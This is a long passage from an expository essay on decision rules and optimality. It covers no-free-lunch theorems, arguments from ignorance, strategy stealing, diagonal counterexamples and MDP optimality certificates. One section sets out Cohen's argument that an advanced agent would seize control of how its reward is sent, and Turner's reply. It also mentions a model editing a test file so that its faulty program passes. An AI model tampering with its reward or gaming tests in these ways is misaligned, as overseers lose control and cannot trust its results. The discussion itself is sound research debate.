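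A similar dispute concerns a no-free-lunch theorem for learning, in which the worst case makes every input equally likely. Critics have often objected that real data are less evenly spread. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) reports this objection and proves a version of the theorem for less even data, so unevenness changes the limit on learning but does not remove it.

Scientists prefer cross-validation to its opposite, and Wolpert thinks this preference must correspond to some belief about which problems are likely, though nobody has managed to write that belief down. Two algorithms with the same average performance can also have very different records against each other, if one loses narrowly on many problems and wins by a lot on a few. Wolpert speculates that such differences might one day justify cross-validation without any assumption about which problems are likely.

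The theorems do limit what a track record can prove. In another of Wolpert's examples, one professor's search algorithms have usually beaten another's. Averaged over all possible worlds, predicting that the winner will keep winning does no better than predicting that the results will reverse. Anyone who defends a decision rule by its past results is therefore assuming that future problems will resemble past ones, which is usually reasonable. The inclusion argument for reward maximisation doesn't need this assumption, but it depends on the maximiser's beliefs being correct.

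### Why a count needs a weighting

We can turn a count of policies into a probability only by deciding how much weight each policy gets, and equal weight is not always a natural choice. In the two-state problem, two of the four fixed policies keep someone who starts in state 1 there for ever, so that outcome has a probability of ½ if each policy gets equal weight. But those two policies produce the same behaviour, so there are only three different courses of behaviour, and the outcome has a probability of ⅓ if each of those gets equal weight instead.

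The right weights depend on how someone arrives at a policy. Seven of the eight umbrella policies for a single day are worse than the best one, but a stranger's chance of using one of those seven need not be 7 in 8, because she didn't choose her policy at random. She has been caught in the rain before, and has probably changed her habits as a result.

Machine learning shows that giving every possibility equal weight can mislead. The great majority of functions that fit a set of yes-or-no examples perfectly are wrong about roughly half of the remaining cases. If training picked one of these functions at random, a trained neural network would usually do no better than guessing on new cases. Trained networks often predict new cases well, so training must favour some of the functions that fit the examples over others.

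To succeed, an argument from the size of the policy space would therefore have to give a reason to assign substantial probability to alternatives that do better. Such reasons exist for particular procedures. If a company has used the same pricing formula since 1990 and its market has changed completely, some other formula would probably earn more now. The change in the market is the reason to think so, and the number of possible formulas adds very little.

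### Cohen and Turner on reward-seeking AI

A dispute about AI involves similar reasoning about what a large set of options makes possible. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) analysed an idealised agent that must learn its goal from its observations. Suppose people send the agent a large reward whenever something about the world satisfies them. The agent may conclude that sending the reward is itself what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this. It then has an incentive to take control of how the reward is sent.

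Whether an agent can achieve something depends on which policies are available to it. In the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Michael Cohen assumes that if we can't conceive of a theoretical argument that rules out an achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough set of actions. He also puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that an extremely advanced agent has no easy way of getting something, because that claim covers a vast number of possible plans.

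Cohen is right that a claim about every possible plan needs an argument, and sometimes there is one. For example, a bishop that starts on a light square can never reach a dark one, however many sequences of moves a player tries. Cohen's own example is an agent that is sealed in a room with its human operator and cares only about the rewards it gets before the room is opened. Tripwires end the session if anything threatens the seal. He thinks theory could rule out interference with the reward in this case. Overall, he allows a deliberately generous 15% chance that his assumption fails for at least a tenth of extremely advanced agents.

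The weaker part of the assumption is the step from "nothing rules it out" to "it is probably possible". A rich set of actions allows more plans, but how likely that makes any particular achievement depends on the achievement, so the problem of weighting comes up again. An agent may also be unable to find a plan that exists. A policy that opens the ten-dial lock on the first try certainly exists, but an agent that doesn't know the combination can't identify it. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen treats finding a plan as a further step and argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably discover such a plan if there was one.

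Even if Cohen's assumption is correct, it doesn't support the rivals of reward maximisation. The plans he has in mind earn a lot of reward in a way the designers didn't want, and a reward maximiser would be the agent most likely to choose them.

Cohen separately claims in his essay that a system can earn reward extremely well in general only by trying to. He imagines a system that is repeatedly given unfamiliar video games and plays each one 50 times. To do well, it has to use the early rounds to find out what produces a high score and then do more of it, which Cohen says amounts to deliberately optimising reward. He accepts exceptions in narrow settings. For example, if reward comes only from winning at chess, a system that tries to win will earn as much reward as one that tries to earn reward.

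In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that training on reward does not normally produce a system that aims at reward, because reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. If a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, the reward probably strengthens computations about rubbish and bins, since those are what the robot was dealing with at the time. The robot may later learn that a button controls its reward, but it has never pressed it. If it already cares about tidying up, it also has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would change what it cares about.

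One reply to Turner is that training selects systems that get a lot of reward. He answers that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot gets reward only on reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours "seek reward", "reach the goal" and "go to red things" equally. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that aim at it. Turner also rejects an appeal to theorems guaranteeing that some learning algorithms will reach the best policy. Those guarantees depend on trying the available actions, and a real system that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

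In the interview, Cohen replies that evolution is a slow and crude optimiser, and that better learning algorithms will much more quickly discard policies that earn less reward. Evolution also has to wait for real events. It has had no time to adapt people to a world with sperm banks, whereas a learning algorithm with a model of the world can train on situations that haven't happened yet. This weakens the comparison with evolution, but it doesn't explain why training would favour reward over something that has always coincided with it. Cohen's explanation relies on the idea that an advanced system will consider both possibilities and find an easy way to test them.

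Cohen and Turner disagree less than it appears, because their claims are partly about different things. Cohen's video-game example is about how a policy must behave. To do very well in unfamiliar games, it must respond to early scores in ways that raise later ones, and Turner need not deny this. The example is weaker evidence about the procedure inside the system, because a lookup table like the card on the door could in principle produce the same moves. No real machine could store such a table for every game, so Cohen is probably right that a successful system would have to do something like testing hypotheses. Turner's argument is about which of the many high-scoring policies training will actually produce.

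Part of the dispute is about words. Cohen says that "it believes reward comes from winning at chess" and "it just wants to win at chess" can describe the same system. Turner accepts that some agents do maximise reward, including AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximiser. His essay covers only one family of learning methods, those that adjust a policy directly and don't use a model of the world to plan ahead. He allows that training on a broad range of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, because reward is what the tasks have in common.

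The remaining disagreement is about how an advanced system would behave if it could get the reward without doing the task. In Cohen's video games this can't happen, because the task is to get a high score. Many policies would have earned the same reward in training but would behave differently once the system could get the reward some other way. Counting those policies won't show which behaviour is more likely, because that depends on how training selects among them.

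Experiments on trained models can help if they separate the two explanations. Suppose a model edits a test file so that its faulty program passes. This choice of reward over the task fits Cohen's account, but Turner's also predicts it if the trick earned reward in training, because training would have strengthened it. A more informative experiment would change what produces the reward, make sure the model knows about the change, and test whether its behaviour follows the reward or stays with the old task or trick. A model that stayed with the old task might well be more useful to its owners, but it would earn less reward than one that followed the change.

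## Not finding a better rule, and proving that none exists

Suppose a researcher spends a year looking for a decision rule that beats reward maximisation by some agreed standard, and finds none. There may be no such rule, or she may have looked in the wrong places. What she should believe and do next depends on which of four states of knowledge she is in.

| State of knowledge | What to believe | What to do |
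|---|---|---|
| Someone has exhibited a better rule | This rule is better, by the stated standard | Switch to it, if that standard is the one that matters |
| Someone has proved that a better rule exists, without exhibiting it | The present rule is not the best | Keep the present rule for now, and consider searching |
| Nobody has found a better rule | It depends on how good the searches were | Keep the present rule, and search if success is likely enough |
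| Someone has proved that no better rule exists | Nothing in the class that the proof covers is better | Stop searching in that class |

People can adopt a better rule only if someone has stated it. The umbrella carrier can change her habits if she learns that she would earn more by taking her umbrella only after a "rainy" forecast. If a mathematician told her only that some policy earns more than hers, she would know that her habits weren't the best, but not what to replace them with.

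If nobody has found a better rule, it doesn't follow that none exists, and someone may still find one. A valid proof that none exists excludes that possibility for the class of rules it covers, but there may be a better rule outside that class.

### When a failed search is evidence

Suppose the researcher began with a probability of 0.5 that a better rule exists. If there is one, her search has an 80% chance of finding it, and she never mistakes a worse rule for a better one. In 100 cases like hers, a better rule exists in 50, and the search finds it in 40 of them. The other 60 searches find nothing, but a better rule exists in 10 of those cases. After a failed search, she should lower her probability to 10/60, or about 0.17.

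Now suppose that the search would find a better rule only 5% of the time if one existed. Out of 100 searches, 97.5 fail on average, and a better rule exists in 47.5 of those cases. Her probability that a better rule exists falls only to about 0.49, so she has learned almost nothing.

Both results come from Bayes' rule. If p is the prior probability that a better rule exists and d is the chance that the search would find it, the probability after a failed search is

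p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Unless p was already 0, this reaches 0 only when d = 1, in which case the search is so thorough that its failure amounts to a proof. The prior also matters, since someone who started at 0.9 would still be at 0.64 after the better search failed.

About 31 failures of the poorer search lower the probability as much as one failure of the better search, but only if each has an independent chance of success. If 31 researchers all try variations on the same idea, we may learn little more from their failures than from a single one. For example, no number of comparisons between Kelly's betting rule and fixed ways of betting would have shown how it did against strategies that change over time.

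Logic textbooks have long called reasoning from a lack of evidence a fallacy, the argument from ignorance. But scientists in many fields routinely draw conclusions from negative results, as Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) point out. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, explain this conflict in terms of probability and conclude that the textbook examples are weak inductive arguments, not unsound ones. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies*, add that people widely accept other arguments with the same structure, so the examples must be weak because of their content. The researcher's two searches fit this account well, since "we looked and found nothing" has the same form in both but is strong evidence when d is 0.8 and very weak evidence when d is 0.05.

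Fallacy Files' *Appeal to Ignorance* gives the example of a timetable. If the timetable lists every departure, a traveller who finds none at a given time can conclude that there isn't one. Computer scientists call this assumption of completeness the closed-world assumption. *Arguing from Ignorance*, a chapter on reasoning in medicine and health, gives two conditions for a sound argument from ignorance: a closed-world assumption and an extensive search.

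The two-state problem has only four fixed policies, so we can find the best one by checking them all, but nobody has a complete list of decision rules. The strength of a failed search as evidence that no better rule exists therefore depends on how extensive the search was, which is hard for the people searching to judge. One way to estimate d, the chance that a search finds a better rule if there is one, is to try the same search method on problems where a better rule is already known and count how often it finds one. Long use of a rule is a poor substitute for this test. Charles Stein showed that a rule statisticians had long thought best could be beaten.

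Whether to search again also depends on how likely the search is to find a better rule if one exists. After the poorer search, the researcher still thinks a better rule is nearly as likely as not to exist, but a second, independent search of the same kind has only a 2.4% chance of finding one (0.49 × 0.05). After the better search, a better rule is much less likely to exist, but another such search has a 13% chance of finding one (0.17 × 0.8). If both searches take the same effort, the better one is more worth repeating.

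### The burden of proof

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a claim, but people who argue about decision rules also disagree about who has the burden of proof. These are separate questions. For example, a jury can acquit because the prosecution hasn't met its burden of proof, without thinking the defendant is probably innocent.

The philosopher Douglas Walton studied how the burden of proof is connected to arguments from ignorance. Walton (1988) asked how the burden of proof is set at the start of a reasoned dialogue and how it binds the participants later. Walton (1995), in *Arguments from Ignorance*, discusses everyday cases in which people properly draw conclusions from a lack of knowledge, as well as improper uses. His case studies include the Salem witchcraft trials.

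According to *Conceptualizing Fallacies* (2002), Walton thinks that whether such an argument is fallacious depends on how someone uses it and on where the burden of proof lies. For example, the conclusion that quintozene, a fungicide, doesn't harm people is supported partly by positive knowledge from experiments, whereas a supposed disproof of God's existence from a lack of evidence has no such support. In Bayesian terms, the experiments had some chance of revealing harm if there was any.

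Anyone who claims that a better rule exists, or that none does, has to support that claim. Someone who says only that she will keep maximising until she sees something better has made neither claim. She can fairly ask a critic to specify the alternative, because she can't follow a rule that nobody has specified. But if the critic can't specify one, she still can't conclude that no better rule exists.

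People often claim, without noticing, that nothing better exists. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen points out that any statement of what something costs implies that there is no cheaper way to get it. A traveller who says that it costs $300 to fly to Rome implies that no cheaper flight exists, but may have checked only three websites.

### A winning strategy that nobody can name

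The game of Chomp shows how someone can prove that a strategy exists without finding it. Two players take turns eating a rectangular chocolate bar. On each turn, a player picks a remaining square and eats it along with every square that is neither above it nor to its right. The top right square is poisonous, and whoever eats it loses.

*Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (Bodwin and Grossman, 2019) gives a short proof, known as a strategy-stealing argument, that the first player can always win if the bar has more than one square. The game is finite and has no draws, so one of the players must have a winning strategy. Suppose the first player eats only the bottom left square. If the second player has no winning reply, that opening wins. Otherwise, the winning reply eats a block that would have included the bottom left square anyway, which leaves the bar exactly as it would be if the first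 player had opened with that move. She could therefore have won by opening with it.

The proof doesn't show whether eating the single square wins, or which opening wins if it doesn't. Eating the single square wins on a bar with two rows but loses on a square bar with three or more rows, where the right opening is to eat everything except the top row and the right-hand column. This leaves an L, and the first player then copies each of her opponent's moves on the other arm until only the poisonous square is left. Most other shapes have no recipe this simple, though computers can find winning moves on bars of moderate size.

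"Make a winning move" is therefore not yet a policy, because it doesn't even specify the first move. In principle, a player could find a winning first move by working backwards through every possible game, but the number of positions grows exponentially with the size of the bar.

Decades can pass between an existence proof and a strategy that people can use. In Hex, two players take turns claiming hexagonal cells on a board, and each tries to connect their own pair of opposite sides. John Nash wrote up a proof in 1952 that the first player can always win. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any move and then use that strategy herself, since an extra cell is never a disadvantage. The first explicit winning strategy for a 7 × 7 board appeared in 2002.

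Bodwin and Grossman show how large the gap can be between knowing that a winning choice exists and finding it. They take any two-player game without draws and let the first player begin by choosing which side to play. She has a winning choice, because one side can force a win. But to choose reliably, she has to work out which side wins the original game, and that may be extremely hard.

That game is contrived, but Bodwin and Grossman prove that the difficulty remains in more natural classes of games that include Chomp and Hex. For games like Chomp, they start with a game whose winner is hard to determine and add one item that every move removes. The first player can always win the new game. Taking only the added item wins exactly when the second player would have won the original game, so anyone who could always find a winning opening could also tell who wins the original.

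Finding the opening is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe that such problems have no efficient solution. The result is about the wider classes, so Chomp and Hex themselves may be easier.

A player with limited computing power may even do better on the side that loses in theory. In another of Bodwin and Grossman's games, one player writes a test, and her opponent wins if he names an input that passes it. If he fails, she wins by naming one, and if she fails too, he wins. In theory he always wins, because he can name a passing input if there is one, and if there is none she can't name one either. But she can choose a secret input and write a test that checks for its scrambled form, much as a website checks a password. He probably can't find a passing input in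 a realistic amount of time, and she then wins by revealing hers.

An existence proof can still be useful in practice. In Hex, even a weak player should prefer to go first, because an extra cell can't hurt. Whether a weak player should go first is less clear in Chomp, where a bad opening can turn a winning position into a losing one.

### A problem built to defeat a given rule

For any deterministic rule that a computer can run, we can build a machine with two buttons. At every step, the machine runs the rule on everything that has happened so far and gives a reward of 1 only for pressing the button the rule doesn't select. Someone who follows the rule never gets any reward, while someone who always presses the other button gets 1 at every step.

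Lattimore and Hutter (2011) use this construction in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* to show that no computable deterministic policy learns to do well in every computable environment. The construction is a diagonal argument, named after Georg Cantor's method of building a number that differs from the first number on a list in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on.

The argument implies that no reward-maximising rule that a computer can run is best in every problem. This holds even if the person following the rule knows exactly how the machine works. If her rule includes predicting its own choice and then doing the opposite, the machine runs that step too. *A Turing test for free will* (2013) shows that predicting one's own decisions has limits in any case, because any general method of predicting a decision maker's choice must sometimes take longer than the decision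 itself.

Choosing by coin toss offers some protection. If the machine has to set which button gives the reward before the coin lands, someone who chooses with a fair coin gets ½ per step on average. She still does worse than someone who always presses the button that gives the reward.

*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) describes a version that also covers rules that randomise. The decision maker can take only one of two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one. Whoever prepares the boxes runs some rule on this same problem, leaves the opaque box empty if the rule permits taking it, and otherwise puts $2,000 inside. The decision maker knows all this.

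| The rule's choice | Opaque box | Someone who follows the rule gets | Someone who takes the other box gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Opaque | Empty | $0 | $1,000 |

Either way, following the rule costs $1,000. If the rule permits both boxes, the opaque one is empty, so someone who always takes the transparent box never gets less than a follower of the rule and may get more. Adding an exception for this problem doesn't help for long, because someone can build a new problem against the amended rule.

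The argument is consistent with the definition of a reward-maximising policy. In each row of the table, one of the boxes is the reward-maximising choice, and anyone may take it. But no general method can always pick that box in the problem built against it. Consider an agent that takes whichever box it expects to have the higher reward. If it believes the opaque box is full, it takes that box, which is therefore empty. If it believes the opaque box is empty, it takes the transparent one, and the opaque box is full. The inclusion argument assumed that the maximiser's beliefs were correct, which is impossible in this problem.

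### Whether such problems are unfair

A defender of a rule could reply that it is unfair to judge the rule by a problem designed to defeat it. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which proposes its own decision theory, accepts that no theory is perfect in every possible scenario. It suggests comparing theories only on fair problems, which reward or punish people only for their actions. A problem in which a mind reader gives people $1 million because she predicts that they follow a particular theory would be unfair by this standard.

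Skalse's problem seems to pass the test. The person who prepares the boxes needs to run the rule but doesn't need to know who will choose or which rule that person follows. Everyone finds the same boxes and gets the same money for the same choice. To exclude the problem, a defender therefore needs a narrower definition of fairness, and *Functional Decision Theory* leaves open whether anyone can formalise a satisfactory one.

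Another reply is that people who follow different rules don't face the same problem, even when they face the same boxes. Someone who knows which rule she follows can draw conclusions about her own choice that she couldn't draw if she followed another rule. Skalse says two decision problems can be equivalent in three ways. They can have the same states, actions and consequences, they can give people the same observations, or they can leave people with the same beliefs. If only problems that match in beliefs count as the same, no rival has beaten reward maximisation. Skalse thinks this reply may work, but notes that it would also rule out some comparisons philosophers want to make, including some in Newcomb's problem, where the contents of a box depend on a prediction of the person's choice.

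One could also say that the rule makes the right choice and loses anyway. In the problem built against it, a rule can earn its followers $1,000 by choosing the transparent box or nothing by choosing the opaque box, but never $2,000. Skalse objects that someone who follows a different rule and takes the $2,000 hasn't made a mistake either, so the right choice would depend on which rule a person already follows.

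The reply is still a good defence of the rule's design, because no change to the rule would let its followers collect the $2,000 in the problem built against the changed version. But anyone who gives it concedes that some other rule does better in this problem. That other rule also loses in the problem built against it, so the diagonal argument doesn't show that any rule is better than all the others.

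The diagonal argument also allows a best rule in a restricted class of problems. Suppose someone will face one of ten problems, each with a clear label and a known best policy. A rule that reads the label and follows the matching policy is best in all ten. The argument produces an eleventh problem in which this rule fails, but that matters only to someone who might face it. They could face it against an opponent who has a copy of their program, but not when dealing with the weather.

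### What an impossibility proof must state

Anyone proving that no rule does better has to specify the rules and problems covered and the standard of comparison. For example, the share of the maximum that a rule can guarantee Schlag and Zapechelnyuk's shopper depends on which offers are possible.

Lattimore and Hutter's results show how much can depend on each part. They study agents that start with no knowledge of their environment, and at each point they compare what the agent can earn from then on with what the best policy could earn. An agent meets the strong standard if this gap shrinks to zero in every environment in the class. It meets the weak standard if the gap's average over time shrinks to zero, so it can keep making mistakes forever if the share of time they take up shrinks to zero. All four results below are about deterministic policies in deterministic, computable environments.

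| Policies | Discounting | Standard | Does any policy meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Any computable kind | Strong | No |
| Computable | Any computable kind | Weak | No |
| All | A constant factor γ | Weak | Yes |
| All | Weight 1/(k(k + 1)) at step k | Weak | No |

The diagonal argument works only for computable policies, because an environment that had to run an uncomputable policy would itself be uncomputable and so fall outside the class. The last two rows differ only in discounting. With weights of 1/(k(k + 1)), half the remaining weight at step t falls at step 2t or later, so the agent looks further ahead over time. It then has to explore for longer and longer stretches, and loses too much reward doing so to meet even the weak standard.

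The proof for the strong standard uses two actions, "up", which gives a reward of ½, and "down", which gives none. A policy that meets the standard must eventually stop making long runs of "down". But there is another environment that is the same except that a long enough run of "down" leads to a reward of 1 at every later step. The policy never makes that run, so it keeps receiving ½ per step, as in the first environment, when it could have had a discounted average of at least ¾.

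Hutter conjectured that AIXI, the theoretical reward maximiser, would meet the weak standard. Lattimore and Hutter report that Laurent Orseau disproved this by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring, and that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior can meet the standard. The agent that Lattimore and Hutter constructed resembles AIXI but explores more, and it meets the standard when the discount factor is constant, so it does better than AIXI by that measure. But no policy has a higher expected reward than AIXI's under AIXI's own prior, so the extra exploration can't raise expected reward under that prior and may lower it.

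Researchers found a way to meet the strong standard once they considered policies that randomise. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent, Inq, that meets it in all computable environments if the agent looks only a bounded distance ahead. Inq explores at random. If the chance of exploring shrinks slowly enough, the expected loss of reward from exploring falls towards zero, but the agent is still certain to try each long run of actions eventually. Inq is not computable, and no computable policy could meet the strong standard in all these environments.

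A policy can meet the standard and still be useless. An agent that destroys itself on its first step satisfies even the strong version, because no policy could earn any reward after that step.

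## Comparing one policy with all others in a fully specified problem

Lattimore and Hutter's agents start with no knowledge of their environment. But someone who knows every state, reward and probability can take a single policy and prove with a short calculation that no other policy earns more, including policies nobody has thought of.

The method applies to Markov decision processes (MDPs), in which the decision maker can see the current state, and that state and her action determine the reward and the probability of each possible next state. Murphy presents the MDP as a simplification of the general case, in which observations may not reveal the state. We also assume finitely many states and actions and a discount factor γ below 1.

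### Testing one change at a time

The value of a policy in a state, V(s), is the expected discounted reward from starting in that state and following the policy. If the policy takes action a in state s, its value is

V(s) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′. The sum is the average value of the next state.

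In the two-state problem, "always stay" earns 1 at every step when it starts in state 1 and 2 at every step when it starts in state 2. With γ = 0.9, its value is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 from state 1 and 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 from state 2.

A single-step deviation takes a different action once and then returns to the policy. Moving once from state 1 earns nothing immediately but leads to state 2, where the policy is worth 20, so the deviation is worth 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18. This is more than the 10 from following the policy in state 1. Moving once from state 2 back to state 1 is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is less than 20.

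According to the policy improvement theorem, making the helpful deviations permanent gives a policy that is better in the states where they helped and no worse in any other. If deviating at the first opportunity is a gain, also deviating at the second can only add to it, and so on. The new policy moves from state 1 and stays in state 2, and we can test it in the same way.

| Policy | Value in state 1 | Value in state 2 | Deviating once in state 1 | Deviating once in state 2 |
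|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in both | 10 | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| Move, then stay | 18 | 20 | 17.2 | 16.2 |

Staying once in state 1 is now worth 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2, and returning once from state 2 is worth 0.9 × 18 = 16.2. Neither deviation improves the policy.

### Why no other policy does better

A rival plan could deviate many times, remember past events, or choose actions at random. Several deviations together can't do better than the original plan if each one does worse on its own.

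Suppose that no single-step deviation improves a policy. Take any rival plan, and let someone follow it for n steps before switching to the policy. If n = 1, she deviates at most once, so she earns at most V(s). (Choosing the deviation by a coin toss doesn't help, because an average of numbers that are at most V(s) is also at most V(s).)

Now suppose that n steps of any rival plan never earn more than the policy, from any state. Someone who follows a rival for n + 1 steps from state s has n steps left after the first, and these are worth at most V in the state she has reached. She would therefore do at least as well by switching to the policy after one step. Deviating only once is worth at most V(s), so the rival's n + 1 steps are also worth at most V(s). By induction, the claim holds for every n.

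That leaves rivals that never switch to the policy. In the two-state problem, the rewards after the first n steps are worth between 0 and 20 × 0.9ⁿ in total, which is less than 0.001 when n = 100. If a rival beat the policy by any amount, we could pick an n large enough that following the rival for n steps and then switching would also beat the policy, which we have just ruled out. Moving from state 1 and staying in state 2 is therefore at least as good as the other three fixed policies and the infinitely many plans that depend on history or chance.

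This last step relies on discounting. Suppose someone chooses at every step between a button with reward 1 and a button with reward 2, and judges policies by their average reward over an endless future. Pressing the second button once doesn't change that average, so no single-step deviation improves "always press the first button", even though "always press the second button" has twice the average reward.

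### Bellman's equation

A policy passes the test if its values satisfy Bellman's optimality equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

The values 18 and 20 satisfy it. The values 10 and 20 don't, because in state 1 the right-hand side is 18.

The equation has only one solution. If we put two guesses at the values into the right-hand side, the largest difference between the results is at most γ times the largest difference between the guesses. Putting in a solution gives the same solution back, so the largest difference between two solutions would stay the same. Because γ is less than 1, that difference must be zero.

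This also gives a way to find the solution, called value iteration. If we start with a guess of 0 for both states and apply the right-hand side repeatedly, we get 1 and 2, then 1.9 and 3.8, then 3.42 and 5.42. These are the most a decision maker can earn from each state with one, two and three steps left. In state 1, she should stay if she has one or two steps left (with two, staying earns 1.9 and moving earns 1.8) and move if she has three. After 73 rounds, both numbers are within 0.01 of the solution, 18 and 20.

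Policy iteration, the method we used in the table, gives the exact answer. Each round either produces a strictly better policy or ends the search, so no policy repeats. There are finitely many fixed policies, so the search must end, and it can end only at a policy that no deviation improves. This proves that a best policy exists and also finds one, whereas the strategy-stealing argument for Chomp proves only that a winning strategy exists.

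### From 10¹⁰⁰ policies to 1,000 comparisons

The earlier problem has ten actions in each of 100 states, which gives 10¹⁰⁰ fixed policies. We can test one policy against all the others by solving 100 linear equations for its values and then making 1,000 comparisons, one for each action in each state. This is why we could infer so little from the number of policies about whether a better one exists.

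Finding a policy that passes the test takes more work, but not prohibitively more. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, note that several methods find the best policy in polynomial time, so the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They also prove that the task is P-complete, so dividing it among many processors probably can't make it very fast, although it can when nothing in the problem is random.

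However, *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* applies these results only to problems that list every state explicitly. A problem described by 30 yes-or-no variables has about a billion states, so even a method whose running time is polynomial in the number of states may be too slow.

The test also uses every number in the problem. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated how much the best policy reveals about an environment whose transition probabilities are unknown. They gave all possible sets of probabilities equal weight and let the reward depend only on the state. Swapping the probabilities of the best action in a state with those of another action then gives an equally likely environment in which the other action is best. Every fixed policy therefore has the same chance of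 being best, and learning which one is best gives n log₂ m bits of information, where n is the number of states and m the number of actions. For 100 states and ten actions, that is about 332 bits. Without knowing the probabilities, we would have no reason to prefer any of the 10¹⁰⁰ policies.

### A certificate that a sceptic can check

Suppose a company sells someone a policy and claims that it is the best one. She doesn't trust the company's software, and she doesn't want to repeat its search. Linear programming offers a solution. A linear program makes a weighted sum as small or as large as possible, subject to linear constraints. For someone who starts in state 1 of the two-state problem, the program is to make V₁ as small as possible, subject to one inequality for each action:

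- V₁ ≥ 1 + 0.9V₁ (stay in state 1)
- V₁ ≥ 0.9V₂ (move)
- V₂ ≥ 2 + 0.9V₂ (stay in state 2)
- V₂ ≥ 0.9V₁ (return)

Any two numbers that satisfy all four inequalities set an upper limit on what any policy can earn, by the same argument we used for rival plans. The numbers 18 and 20 satisfy them, so no policy can earn more than 18 starting from state 1. The numbers 19 and 21 also satisfy them but give a looser limit of 19.

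Every linear program has a partner called its dual. In the dual of this one, the variables are how often each action is taken, with later uses discounted, and the objective is to maximise total reward. The company's policy moves once at the start, which counts as 1. It then stays in state 2 for ever, which counts as 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. The sceptic can check that these counts describe a possible course of behaviour. Every visit to state 2 follows a "move" or an earlier "stay" there, so the count for state 2 should be 0.9 × (1 + 9) = 9, which matches the count above. The total reward is 1 × 0 + 9 × 2 = 18.

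The policy therefore earns 18, and no policy can earn more. The counts also show why the ceiling cannot be lower than 18. Multiplying the third inequality by nine and simplifying gives 0.9V₂ ≥ 18, and adding the second inequality gives V₁ ≥ 18.

For the larger problem, the sceptic would have to check 1,000 inequalities and 100 equations, but she wouldn't need to know how the company found its numbers. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) points out that a policy on its own is harder to check, because its user has to calculate what it achieves.

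An imperfect certificate can still be useful. If the company could supply only the ceiling of 19, the sceptic would know that the company's policy was within 1 of the best. This difference between the ceiling and the floor is called the duality gap. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses it to bound the error in the calculated probability of reaching a goal.

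Without discounting, the inequalities alone may not be enough. Suppose a room's only door leads back into the same room, and someone claims that a person inside will reach the street with probability 1. The equation for the room requires only that this probability equal itself, so both the claimed value, 1, and the correct value, 0, satisfy it. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) solves this by adding a second number for each state, an upper bound on its distance from the goal. The false claim then fails the check because the room's distance would have to be one more than itself, which is impossible for a finite number.

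Chatterjee and colleagues wanted certificates because the programs that solve these problems can go wrong through ordinary bugs, unsound algorithms, rounding errors or mistakes in other companies' software. They extended Storm, an existing program for analysing MDPs, to produce certificates, and used it to certify reference results in a standard set of benchmark problems.

### Proofs checked by computer

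The sceptic still has to trust the theorem that a valid certificate rules out a better policy, and the program that checks the certificate. Proof assistants such as Coq, Isabelle and Lean can help with both. The user writes definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language, and a program called the kernel checks every step. As *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2022) explains for Isabelle, bugs in the tools around the kernel can't produce a false theorem, because the kernel rejects invalid proofs. The kernel could have a bug, but it is small enough for people to examine closely.

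Chevallier and Fleuriot (2021), in *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL*, proved in Isabelle that finite MDPs have an optimal policy, that policy iteration finds one in finite time, and that value iteration finds a policy as close to optimal as the user likes. *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (2024) combined a verified algorithm with a certificate for problems described by several variables. The algorithm relies on an unverified linear-programming solver, so a verified checker tests the solver's answers. Chatterjee and colleagues also used Isabelle to prove that their certificates are sound and to produce a verified checker.

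More recent work uses Lean. *TorchLean* (2026), a library for neural networks, includes proofs that the operation on the right-hand side of Bellman's equation brings any two guesses closer together. *Optimal strategies in the all-heads coin game* (2026) finds the best strategies for a single coin game, supported by about 3,700 lines of Lean. The AI model Claude Opus 4.7 produced most of the formal proof under the author's guidance and review. Lean's kernel checks the proof, so readers don't have to trust the AI model's reasoning. They do need to know that the Lean theorems mean the same as the paper's, and the paper lists which Lean theorem corresponds to each result.

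*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) treats translating a theorem into Lean and proving the translated theorem as separate tasks. Lean can automatically check the proof, but not the translation. For example, if someone defined "policy" to exclude plans that depend on history, Lean could correctly verify that no policy does better than a given one, but the theorem would be weaker than it looked because it wouldn't cover those plans.

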